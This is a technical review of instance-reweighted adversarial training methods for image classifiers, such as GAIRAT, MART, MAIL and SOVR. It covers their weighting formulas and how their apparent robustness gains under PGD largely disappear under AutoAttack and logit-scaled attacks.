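If a network has too little capacity to resist attacks on every training image, training could concentrate on the images that determine where the decision boundary runs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues drew this conclusion from their account of crowding out, and GAIRAT puts it into practice. Plain adversarial training counts the loss on every image equally, while GAIRAT minimises a weighted average:

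$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,L(\theta,\tilde{x}_i,y_i),\qquad \omega_i\ge 0,\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i=1$$

Here x̃ᵢ is training image i after the attack and ωᵢ is its weight. The weights average 1, so they change how much each image counts relative to the others but not the total weight. Among images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, one farther from the decision boundary cannot get more weight than one closer to it.

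### From attack steps to weights

GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to cause an error. κ starts at zero. Before each of the attack's K steps, the network classifies the current version of the image, and κ goes up by one if the answer is still right. The attack runs for all K steps even if the image crosses the boundary early, so the network still trains on the strongest adversarial example that PGD finds. Counting adds almost no computation because PGD already runs the network on the image at every step.

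With K = 10, the last check comes just before the tenth step, so κ = 10 covers both images that are first misclassified after the tenth step and images that are still classified correctly when the attack ends.

The next step turns κ into a raw weight:

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so w lies between 0 and 1. As κ goes from 0 to K, the term 5(1 − 2κ/K) falls from 5 to −5, and the weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The constant λ shifts the curve sideways, so for K = 10 the weight is one half at κ = 5 + λ. An infinite λ gives every image the same weight, which is plain adversarial training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues presented the formula as a heuristic and left open how best to choose the weights.

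Finally, GAIRAT divides each raw weight by the sum of the raw weights in the batch. Take a batch of ten images with K = 10, λ = 0 and κ values of 0, 0, 2, 5, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 10. The raw weights add up to 3.50, which gives these shares:

| κ | Images | Raw weight w | Share of the batch, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.99995 | 28.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9975 | 28.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.07% |
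| 10 | 5 | 0.00005 | 0.001% |

Plain adversarial training would give each image 10% of the weight, so the five guarded images would have half. GAIRAT gives those five less than 0.01% in total, and four of the ten images determine almost the whole update. The formula gives nearly the same weight to an image that is misclassified before the attack starts and one that is misclassified after two steps, but almost none to images with κ above 7. Lowering λ to −1 cuts the share of the image with κ = 5 from 14% to under 4%.

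The team also tried two gentler curves. One was a straight line, 1 − κ/(K + 1), which would give the five guarded images 11% of the weight in this batch. The other was a sigmoid, which at λ = 0 is the same curve as the tanh formula at half the steepness. All three curves lowered accuracy on unaltered images by a similar amount, but the steep tanh curve gave the highest accuracy under twenty-step PGD. Smaller values of λ raised this robust accuracy further but also reduced accuracy on unaltered images more.

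GAIRAT applies the weights only after a burn-in period, during which every image has a weight of 1. Early in training the decision boundary is still crude, so an image's distance to it is a poor guide to how much the image matters. In the main experiments, the burn-in ended when the learning rate first fell, for example after epoch 30 of 100 for ResNet-18. A shorter burn-in gave more robustness but slightly lower ordinary accuracy. A longer one gave slightly more robustness than plain adversarial training, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

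An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has κ = 0 whether it lies just across the decision boundary or deep inside the wrong class. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues wrote that one might discard the distant ones as outliers, but they did not consider outliers and gave all these images the largest weight. A mislabelled photograph would therefore usually get as much weight as any image in the batch, at least until the network memorised its label.

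### The blocking effect

The idea that examples near the boundary matter most is older than adversarial training. A support vector machine is a classifier that finds the widest gap between two classes, and its boundary depends only on the points at the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of that edge. AdaBoost trains a series of simple classifiers and gives more weight each time to the examples that the previous ones got wrong. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a power of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class, so examples the network already correctly classifies with confidence contribute little to the loss.

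These methods identify important examples by their errors or losses. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argued that the blocking effect makes the loss too unreliable for this purpose in adversarial training. This could matter because an image's cross-entropy gradient on the logit of its true class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. In ordinary training, a well-fitted image might have p = 0.999 and a difficult one p = 0.2, so it would take 800 well-fitted images to match the gradient of one difficult image. If the easy image reaches only p = 0.7 under attack, three such images outweigh the difficult one, and a guarded majority can dominate the batch even though each image in it has a fairly small loss.

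These numbers are only illustrative, and evidence suggests that the loss keeps much of its ability to distinguish images. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) plotted the logit margin, the gap between the true class's logit and its highest rival, for every CIFAR-10 training image under attack. After plain adversarial training, the images formed two clear groups, one with large margins and one with margins near zero. Cross-entropy depends on the same logits, so it must still separate the two groups to some degree. The blocking effect may weaken the signal without erasing it, in which case a method that amplified the signal could still get its weights from the loss.

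### GAIRAT's gains under PGD

The main test used a 32-layer Wide ResNet (WRN-32-10) on CIFAR-10, trained for 120 epochs with learning rate cuts at epochs 60, 90 and 110. Weighting began after epoch 60, with λ = 0. The table gives the median accuracy over five runs, in percent. PGD-20 is a twenty-step attack, and PGD+ runs forty steps from each of five random starting points.

| Training method | Checkpoint | Unaltered images | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
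|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Best | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| Plain adversarial training | Final | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| GAIRAT | Best | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| GAIRAT | Final | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |

Under PGD-20, GAIRAT gained 5.85 points at the best checkpoint and 7.03 at the final one, and lost just over one point on unaltered images. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) showed that multiplying the logits by a constant during the attack lowers GAIRAT's robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT does worse than plain adversarial training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had already seen both methods drop to around 40% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which targets the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy. They attributed the drop to a mismatch between that attack and the one used in training.

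The original results already gave reason for caution. At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT's lead over plain adversarial training shrank from 5.85 points under PGD-20 to 4.33 under PGD+, although both attacks are forms of PGD on the same loss. The discrepancy between the attacks was larger for GAIR-TRADES, which combines the weights with TRADES. Its best checkpoint scored 63.32% under PGD-20 and 56.77% under PGD+, a difference of more than six points, compared with about two for ordinary TRADES.

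The evidence that GAIRAT relieves robust overfitting is also mixed. Under PGD-20, accuracy falls by 5.2 points from the best to the final checkpoint with plain adversarial training and by 4.1 points with GAIRAT. Under PGD+, it falls by 5.2 points with plain adversarial training and by 5.3 with GAIRAT. Most of the gain therefore comes from higher accuracy throughout, not from a smaller decline. The weights did delay the peak, from just after the first learning-rate cut to epoch 90 or 92, just after the second.

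In the ResNet-18 experiments, GAIRAT had lower robust error than plain adversarial training on test images but higher robust error on training images. Under the crowding-out explanation, giving less weight to guarded images, as GAIRAT does, should free capacity for attackable ones. If it had done so without harming the guarded ones, training error should have been lower, not higher. The total error does not show which group caused the increase, but GAIRAT seems to work at least partly by fitting the training set less closely, as early stopping does.

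### Misclassified images in MMA and MART

Two earlier methods also treated training images unequally, but they differ in how they handle images that the network misclassifies. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) gave each image its own perturbation budget. They argued that a single ε is arbitrary and that images differ in how much change they can tolerate. Their method, max-margin adversarial training, defines an image's margin as the length of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it, and tries to enlarge the margins directly.

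For each correctly classified image, the method first runs PGD with a starting budget to find a direction of attack. It then searches along that direction, by repeated halving, for the point where the classification flips, and trains the network on the perturbed image at that point. Ding, Sharma and colleagues proved that lowering the loss there, with a suitable step size, increases the margin. For example, if an image crosses the boundary at 3/255 and an update makes the network classify that perturbed image correctly, the next attack has to go farther. An image whose margin exceeds a set threshold drops out of the loss until the margin shrinks again. Misclassified images have no margin to enlarge, so the network trains on them without any attack.

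They also used margins to reinterpret plain adversarial training. When ε is smaller than an image's margin, training raises a lower bound on that margin. When ε is larger, for example 8/255 for an image with a margin of 3/255, training raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself may not grow.

MMA and GAIRAT both discount images far from the decision boundary. For attackable images near the boundary, GAIRAT keeps the full perturbation budget and increases their weight in the loss, while MMA reduces the budget to just beyond what the network can withstand. The smaller budget makes training easier for a network with limited capacity.

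An experiment by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, casts doubt on MMA's treatment of misclassified images. They adversarially trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which misclassified 13% of the unaltered training images. For comparison, they chose an equally large group of correctly classified images. Then they retrained the network several times, changing the treatment of one group at a time, and tested it with PGD-20.

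Training on the misclassified images without attacking them lowered the final robustness drastically, while doing this with the correctly classified images lowered it only slightly. Replacing PGD with the weaker FGSM attack had almost no effect for the misclassified group but tended to reduce robustness for the other. Adding a penalty like the one in TRADES to the loss helped with both groups, but far more with the misclassified one. The experiment is not an exact test of MMA, because it fixed the misclassified group in advance, whereas MMA checks at every step which images are misclassified. Still, it suggests that attacking misclassified images during training contributes a good deal to robustness.

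The resulting method, MART, builds this into the loss for each image:

$$-\log p_y(\hat{x})-\log\!\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat{x})\Big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

Here x is the unaltered image, x̂ is its adversarial version, p_k is the probability the network assigns to class k, and y is the true class. The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the adversarial example. The second penalises confidence in the strongest wrong class. The third, weighted by β, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to pull the network's outputs on x and x̂ together.

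The last factor makes MART a weighting method. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image, the third term gets a tenth of its full weight, and at 0.2 it gets eight tenths. Wang, Zou and colleagues preferred this continuous weight to a yes-or-no test of whether the network classifies the image correctly, because training can then adjust the probability itself.

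MART does not reweight the cross-entropy term. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replaced MART's factor 1 − p_y(x) with GAIRAT's weight, the results hardly changed. When they put the GAIRAT weight on the cross-entropy term instead, the combination beat both MART and MMA under PGD-20.

### Margins and entropy in place of step counts

The step count κ is a crude measure, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*. They ran PGD for up to fifty steps on one image. The loss stopped rising after about fourteen steps, and the image survived the attack, which gave it the highest possible κ. PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size succeeded on the same image at step fifteen. So κ depends on the path the attack takes. κ also has only eleven possible values when K is 10, and the group at κ = 10 in CIFAR-10 still contained some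 vulnerable images.

Their method, MAIL, uses the network's output probabilities instead. The probabilistic margin of an image is the probability of its true class minus that of the strongest rival. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is 0.2. On the boundary it is zero, and for a misclassified image it is negative. One can measure it on the unaltered image or on the adversarial example, and the second gave slightly better results. A third version takes the drop in the true class's probability between the unaltered image and the first altered version that fools the network. The weight is then

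$$w=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma\,(PM-b)\big)$$

where PM is the probabilistic margin, γ sets how steep the curve is, and b is the margin at which the weight equals one half. As in GAIRAT, the weights are relative to the batch and start after a burn-in period, which lasts until the learning rate first drops.

Under PGD, MAIL's finer measure made little difference, so the coarseness of κ was evidently not limiting GAIRAT's accuracy on this test. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MAIL reached 55.25% accuracy against a 100-step attack, compared with 54.81% for GAIRAT and 48.91% for plain adversarial training. With WRN-32-10, the figures were 58.86%, 58.74% and 49.43%.

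MAIL also complicates the idea that weighting favours images near the boundary, because its settings give more weight to images far on the wrong side. When Wang, Liu and colleagues combined MAIL with plain adversarial training, they set γ to 10 and b to −0.5. An adversarial example exactly on the boundary then gets a raw weight of 0.007, while one that the network misclassifies with a margin of −0.9 gets 0.98. With TRADES, they used γ = 2 and b = 0, which give much closer weights of 0.5 and 0.86.

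Kim, Tack and colleagues, in *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*, thought that this kind of emphasis was a mistake. They found that extra weight on misclassified images, or on those with the worst margins, made the network's internal representations of different classes overlap. More adversarial examples then had uncertain outputs and labels that were easy to flip, which made the network vulnerable despite its good results under PGD. Their method, EWAT, weights each adversarial example in proportion to the entropy of the network's output, which is

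$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is highest when the probabilities are spread evenly and close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability. It does not depend on the label. An adversarial example that the network misclassifies with 99% confidence has as little entropy as one that it classifies correctly with 99% confidence, so EWAT gives both a small weight. GAIRAT would give the misclassified example a large weight, and it would give the correctly classified one almost no weight if the attack never made the network misclassify it.

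### Weights derived from the loss

Sow and colleagues objected that all such formulas are guesses about geometry, and they derived the weights from an optimisation problem instead. They were also concerned about unevenness between classes: adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 49% robust accuracy on average and only 14% on the weakest class. Their framework is "doubly robust" because it guards against the worst change to each image and also against the worst distribution of weight over the images. For M training images with adversarial losses ℓᵢ, it solves

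$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\,\ell_i-r\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\log(Mw_i)$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The maximisation moves weight towards the images with the highest losses. Without the second sum, it would put all the weight on the single worst image, which makes training unstable. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal weights, and r sets the price of departing from them.

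The best weights have an exact formula. Setting the derivative with respect to each wᵢ equal to a common constant, because the weights must add up to 1, gives

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/r)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\ell_j/r)}$$

With r = 1 and losses of 0.1, 1 and 2, the three images get 10%, 24% and 66% of the weight. A very large r makes the weights nearly equal, and a very small r puts nearly all the weight on the image with the highest loss.

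Bilevel optimisation, in which the solution of one problem enters another, is therefore used only for the attack, not for finding the example weights. The inner problem finds the change δ for each image, possibly with a different loss from the one used in training, and the outer problem adjusts the network. To compute how the best attack shifts as the network changes, Sow's team added a penalty that keeps δ strictly inside the budget, which makes the solution differentiable. Their algorithm also keeps a running average of the exponential terms, because a single batch would give a biased estimate of the gradient.

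They proved that the algorithm converges to a point where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes that each attack problem has a single best solution, but the searches by Mądry and colleagues ended at many different maxima.

On CIFAR-10, the three versions of the method scored between 57.65% and 58.71% under PGD-20, compared with 55.12% for MAIL, 54.81% for GAIRAT and 49.29% for plain adversarial training. On the three weakest classes, they reached about 40%, against 28% for plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, they scored about the same as plain adversarial training. The PGD results count against the strong form of the blocking effect, since weights based only on the loss did better than weights based on attack steps. But the method involves more guesswork than its derivation suggests. The exponential formula follows from the choice of the Kullback-Leibler penalty, another penalty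 would give another formula, and r still needs tuning.

These rules differ most in how they treat images on the wrong side of the boundary. Suppose a batch holds three adversarial examples and, for simplicity, only two classes have any probability. The network gives the true class 0.05 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 0.95 in the third. The formulas then divide the weight as follows, with r set to 1 for the doubly robust method:

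| Rule | Confidently wrong | On the boundary | Confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL with plain adversarial training | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| Doubly robust reweighting | 86.8% | 8.7% | 4.6% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 57.2% | 33.3% | 9.5% |
| EWAT | 18.2% | 63.6% | 18.2% |

Only EWAT gives the most weight to examples on the boundary, although the usual argument for reweighting, including the comparison with support vectors, is that examples near the boundary matter most. An example that the network gets confidently wrong may be an outlier that no amount of weight will help.

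### Learned weights and intermediate difficulty

Later methods also treat examples unequally, but in different ways. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) replaces the fixed formula with a learned mapping from margin to weight. It also uses the margins to several classes, because an attack often pushes an image into a class other than the one with the smallest margin. A single margin, like the one in MAIL, can therefore be measured against the wrong class. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, followed MART in changing the regularisation term, and applied more regularisation to images that are easy to attack.

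*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) studies conformal inference, which makes a classifier output a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. Smaller sets are more useful. Because a network may lack the capacity to fit all adversarial training data, especially when there are many classes, the method weights each image by where its true class ranks in the network's predicted probabilities. Images whose true class ranks first are already classified correctly, and those whose true class ranks far down the list are probably outliers that the network cannot learn. The method gives the most weight to images between these extremes, so unlike GAIRAT it does not use limited capacity on the hardest images.

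## How weighted training fares against stronger attacks

The gains of GAIRAT and its successors came from tests with PGD, the same kind of attack used in training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also used PGD to choose which checkpoints to report. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of network with a different loss, or without gradients, most of the gains disappeared, and several weighted methods did much worse than plain adversarial training.

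### Multiplying the logits by ten

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), Hitaj and colleagues retrained GAIRAT's Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with a slightly altered PGD, which multiplies the network's logits by a constant α before computing the loss. This scaling is used only to find the adversarial image and doesn't change how the network classifies it. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, as originally reported and with α = 10.

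| Training method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

They tried values of α from 0.01 to 100. Plain and friendly adversarial training were weakest at α = 1, which is the ordinary attack, while GAIRAT was weakest at α = 10. When each network is attacked at its weakest scale, GAIRAT is 2.8 points behind plain adversarial training under PGD-20, instead of 7.0 points ahead. The figures for plain adversarial training may come from two different networks, since the unscaled figures are from an earlier paper and the scaled ones are from a publicly released model. The sweep over α supports the same conclusion without relying on that comparison.

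The scale matters because of the form of the cross-entropy gradient. If z_k is the logit of class k and y is the true class, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L=\alpha\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big),\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

Each term of the sum pushes the image towards one wrong class and away from the true one. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the α in front has no effect, but the α inside the probabilities does affect the attack because the probabilities determine the weight of each wrong class.

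Suppose the true class has a logit of 0.5, its closest rival 0.3, and the other eight classes 0. The probabilities are then nearly equal, and the closest rival gets only 14% of the weight that the loss gradient gives to the wrong classes. PGD therefore pushes mostly towards the other eight classes, which it is unlikely to reach. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the closest rival's share to 72%, and the attack then moves mainly towards the nearest decision boundary.

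Logits can also be too large, as Croce and Hein described. Kanai and colleagues measured an average logit margin of about 7 on attacked CIFAR-10 training images for a Wide ResNet after plain adversarial training, and about 0.7 after GAIRAT. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the first margin to 70, where the gradient nearly vanishes, but raises GAIRAT's only to 7, about the size at which PGD already works well against plain adversarial training.

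### Why more PGD steps did not reveal the problem

Hitaj and colleagues described GAIRAT's weakness as gradient masking. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget but the gradient of the attack's loss does not lead to them. This often happens by accident, and it makes a network look robust because the attack fails to find those examples.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had checked whether their attack was too short. They ran PGD with 10 to 100 steps on one best and one final checkpoint of each method, and robust accuracy levelled off. Hitaj and colleagues noted that even 200 very small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. But extra steps follow the same loss, so they only show that the attack has converged. If the loss gives most of its weight to distant classes, a longer attack converges to the same weak result. Random restarts change only the starting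 point, not the loss.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist that Carlini and colleagues drew up in 2019 for testing robustness. According to the checklist, researchers should verify that attacks have converged, use a diverse set of attacks, and adapt them to the defence. GAIRAT's original PGD tests met only the first of these requirements.

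Attacks that don't use the network's gradients provide a separate check. One of them, SPSA, estimates the gradient by querying the network many times with slightly changed images, so it should normally do worse than an attack like PGD that has the exact gradient. SPSA did do worse against Kanai's adversarially trained ResNet-18, which kept 52.5% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 56.8% under SPSA. But it did better against GAIRAT, which kept 62.0% under PGD and only 47.4% under SPSA.

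Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, found the same reversal on a Wide ResNet. GAIRAT's accuracy was 57.09% under PGD, but lower under two gradient-free attacks, at 52.15% under SPSA and 51.97% under Square Attack. Against plain adversarial training, the gradient-free attacks were weaker than PGD, as expected.

### Results under AutoAttack

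Hitaj and colleagues suspected that GAIRAT would do badly against AutoAttack, but they did not run it. Kanai and colleagues ran it on all the main weighting methods in a 2022 paper, revised in 2023. They trained each network three times with a budget of 8/255 and kept the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD on the test images. The table gives average robust accuracy in percent. The SVHN and CIFAR-100 networks are ResNet-18s.

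| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.0 | 51.9 | 45.6 | 23.7 |
| MART | 46.9 | 50.4 | 46.9 | 23.9 |
| MMA | 37.2 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 18.4 |
| GAIRAT | 37.7 | 41.8 | 37.6 | 19.8 |
| MAIL | 39.6 | 43.3 | 41.2 | 16.7 |
| EWAT | 48.2 | 51.6 | 47.6 | 23.5 |
| TRADES | 48.8 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 23.2 |

MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL are about 4 to 11 points behind plain adversarial training in every column. The ranking under PGD was almost the opposite. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, GAIRAT leads plain adversarial training by 9.5 points under 100-step PGD but trails it by 10.3 under AutoAttack. GAIRAT and plain adversarial training both gain about four points from the larger Wide ResNet, so the gap between them stays about the same.

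MART and EWAT do not fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, EWAT matches plain adversarial training and MART is slightly behind it. On SVHN, MART beats plain adversarial training by 1.3 points and EWAT beats it by 2.0. On CIFAR-100, both are within 0.2 points of it.

MART and EWAT do not reduce the loss weight on guarded images. MART leaves the cross-entropy unweighted and varies only the strength of an extra penalty. In Kanai's description, EWAT adds an entropy-weighted loss to the ordinary loss, so each image's loss is multiplied by 1 plus its entropy weight. GAIRAT and MAIL, by contrast, give attackable images more weight by giving guarded ones less.

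### What happened to the margins

Plain adversarial training leaves one group of CIFAR-10 training images with large logit margins and another with margins near zero. To find out why weighting failed, Kanai and colleagues examined the same margins for the weighted methods. The large-margin group had disappeared, and GAIRAT and MAIL had a single sharp peak near zero, although weighting is intended to move the images near zero towards larger margins. On ResNet-18, the average margin was 3.66 for plain adversarial training, 2.25 for EWAT, 0.26 for GAIRAT, 0.03 for MAIL and −0.56 for MMA.

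A large margin protects an image if the logits change slowly enough. If L_k is the most that logit k can change per unit of ℓ∞ change in the image, no attack within the budget can succeed as long as

$$z_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}z_k(x)\ \ge\ \big(L_y+\max_k L_k\big)\,\varepsilon$$

If every logit changes by at most 40 per unit of input change, a perturbation of 8/255 changes each one by at most about 1.25. It can lower the true class's logit and raise another's, shrinking the margin by up to about 2.5, so a margin of 3 is safe but a margin of 0.3 may not be.

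Margins alone are weak evidence, because dividing all logits by ten divides the margins by ten without changing any classification. The inequality avoids this problem because the division shrinks both sides equally. Kanai and colleagues therefore counted the images that fail the inequality, using the size of the logits' gradients at each image in place of the true L. This undercounts the images at risk, because the logits may change faster elsewhere in the neighbourhood. Most of the weighted networks still had a larger share of failing images than the network trained with plain adversarial training, and on the test images a larger share was associated with lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

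The gradients also explain the good PGD results. GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest cross-entropy gradients, although their margins were tiny. Small gradients give little guidance to an attack that follows them, even where a decision boundary is close.

These histograms give no sign that capacity passed from guarded images to attackable ones. Under the crowding-out explanation of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, guarded images take capacity that attackable ones need, so the attackable images should have improved when GAIRAT nearly removed the guarded ones from the loss late in training. They did not improve, and the guarded images lost their margins. Guarded images apparently need continued training to stay guarded. The experiment leaves open whether a gentler reduction would have helped.

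### Training on a second attack

On Kanai's ResNet-18, GAIRAT's robust accuracy was 24.3 points lower against AutoAttack than against 100-step PGD, while the drop for plain adversarial training was 4.5 points. Both methods train only on PGD, so the choice of training attack cannot fully explain GAIRAT's larger drop. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against all attacks. They argued that a defence trained on one attack cannot be expected to withstand every other, and suggested training on several.

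They did try a mixture, for a network with 500,000 extra images. They started from robust self-training, a method by Carmon and colleagues (2019) that gives the extra images labels from an ordinary classifier and then trains with a loss like that of TRADES. Their version attacks each image twice, once with PGD and once with the Carlini-Wagner attack, and minimises

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\Big[\omega\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x})\,\|\,f(x)\big)+(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x}_{CW})\,\|\,f(x)\big)\Big]$$

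Here x̃ is the PGD example, x̃_CW is the Carlini-Wagner example, and ω is GAIRAT's raw weight, between 0 and 1. The Carlini-Wagner attack targets the gap between logits, so multiplying all logits by a constant does not change the sign of its gradient, and small logits do not misdirect it.

With a Wide ResNet, Carmon's method reached 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack with weights and 59.53% without them, a difference of 11 images out of 10,000. Accuracy on unaltered images was 0.33 points lower with weights.

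The mixture is also hardly a weighting method, because its two weights add up to 1 for every image and so give each image the same total weight in the penalty. GAIRAT's weight now determines which attack an image trains on instead of how much the image counts. An image with κ = 2 trains almost entirely on its PGD example, and one with κ = 8 almost entirely on its Carlini-Wagner example. The result therefore shows that the scheme can be made harmless, but it gives no evidence that unequal weights help.

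### Changing the loss instead of its weight

Kanai and colleagues still thought that training should treat the images near the boundary differently. They concluded that a larger weight on the cross-entropy is a poor way to do it, and supported this with a simplified problem. Imagine that training could move the logits of a single image directly, starting from zero, by following the gradient of its loss. After a long time t, with K classes and a weight w, the margin under cross-entropy is about

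$$m_{\mathrm{CE}}\approx\log\!\big(Kwt+1-(K-1)\log(K-1)\big)$$

The weight appears only inside the logarithm, so multiplying it by a factor c eventually adds log c to the margin. In the earlier GAIRAT example with ten images, the most attackable images got 2.9 times their usual weight, which would add about 1 to their margins. The guarded images in that batch lost almost all of their weight.

They proposed the one-vs-the-rest loss, which treats a classifier with K classes as K separate yes-or-no decisions:

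$$L_{\mathrm{OVR}}=-z_y+\sum_{k}\log\!\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

This loss falls to zero only if the true class's logit becomes large and positive and every other logit becomes large and negative, whereas cross-entropy can fall when the true logit rises above the others. In the simplified problem, the margin grows as 2 log(wt + 1), so it approaches twice the margin under cross-entropy, whatever the weights. In actual adversarial training, the ratio between the average margins at the last epoch was 1.87 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 1.76 on SVHN and 1.56 on CIFAR-100.

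Their method, SOVR, sorts each batch by logit margin under attack. It applies the new loss, multiplied by a constant, to the M% of images with the smallest margins and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it reached 49.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for plain adversarial training. It gained 1.2 points with the Wide ResNet, 2.9 on SVHN and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. Under 100-step PGD it did worse than plain adversarial training, at 50.9% against 52.5%, so anyone comparing the two by PGD alone would have rejected SOVR.

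SOVR's gain is modest, and it had two hyperparameters to tune. TRADES, which treats all images alike, is within 0.6 points of SOVR on CIFAR-10 and ahead of it on SVHN. Using SOVR for the part of the TRADES loss computed on unaltered images gave the best result in all four settings, for example 49.8% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

As M rose, the margins on the training images kept growing, but so did the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at M = 40. Applying the new loss to every image gave worse results, so the benefit depends on treating images differently.

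### Newer weighting methods

Several groups have since reported AutoAttack results for weighting methods on CIFAR-10. The table lists these results in percent, and the last column gives each group's best result with a method of its own.

| Study | Plain adversarial training | GAIRAT | MAIL | TRADES | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 44.90 | 33.35 | 44.22 | 48.10 | 50.60 (MAIL with TRADES) |
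| Kanai and colleagues | 48.0 | 37.7 | 39.6 | 48.8 | 49.8 (SOVR with TRADES) |
| Fakorede and colleagues | 47.92 | 32.89 | 44.22 | 48.32 | 51.03 (VIR with TRADES) |
| Sow and colleagues | 45.22 | 41.10 | 44.08 | – | 45.58 (doubly robust) |

GAIRAT comes last in every row. The other results are harder to compare because the baseline varies by three points, more than most of the claimed gains. The best doubly robust version beats its own baseline by 0.36 points but scores below the baselines of Kanai and Fakorede.

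The rows are also not all independent. Fakorede's figure for MAIL, including its standard deviation, is identical to that of Wang, Liu and colleagues. Sow's figures for GAIRAT on unaltered images and under PGD also match theirs, but the AutoAttack figures differ by almost eight points. Kanai's lower result for MAIL may come from its settings, which list the offset b as 0.5, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues used −0.5.

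Doubly robust reweighting did better on two other datasets. Under AutoAttack, it scored up to 49.13% on SVHN, compared with 46.27% for plain adversarial training, and 34.59% on STL-10, compared with 32.58%. It was slightly behind on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. The main argument for the method was its roughly 12-point gain on the weakest classes of CIFAR-10, but Sow and colleagues measured that gain only with PGD, so it may shrink under AutoAttack as the average gain did.

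Fakorede and colleagues thought that GAIRAT and MAIL failed because they cut the influence of the less vulnerable images too far. Their method, VIR, bases its weight on the unaltered image x as well as on the adversarial example x̂:

$$w=\alpha\,e^{-\gamma\,p_y(x)}\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)+\beta$$

VIR's weight is large if the network has little confidence in the true class and the attack changes its output a lot, and the constant β sets a minimum. With plain adversarial training, VIR gained about 3 to 7 points under PGD in five settings that covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, the differences ranged from −0.03 to +0.36 points. Unlike GAIRAT's weight, VIR's did not noticeably reduce robustness to AutoAttack, but hardly any of the PGD gain remained under that attack.

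Applying VIR to the smoothing penalty in TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all five settings, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. Accuracy on unaltered images fell in four settings, including a 2.9-point drop on SVHN. Weighting the smoothing penalty is safer than weighting the cross-entropy because every image keeps its full loss for the correct label.

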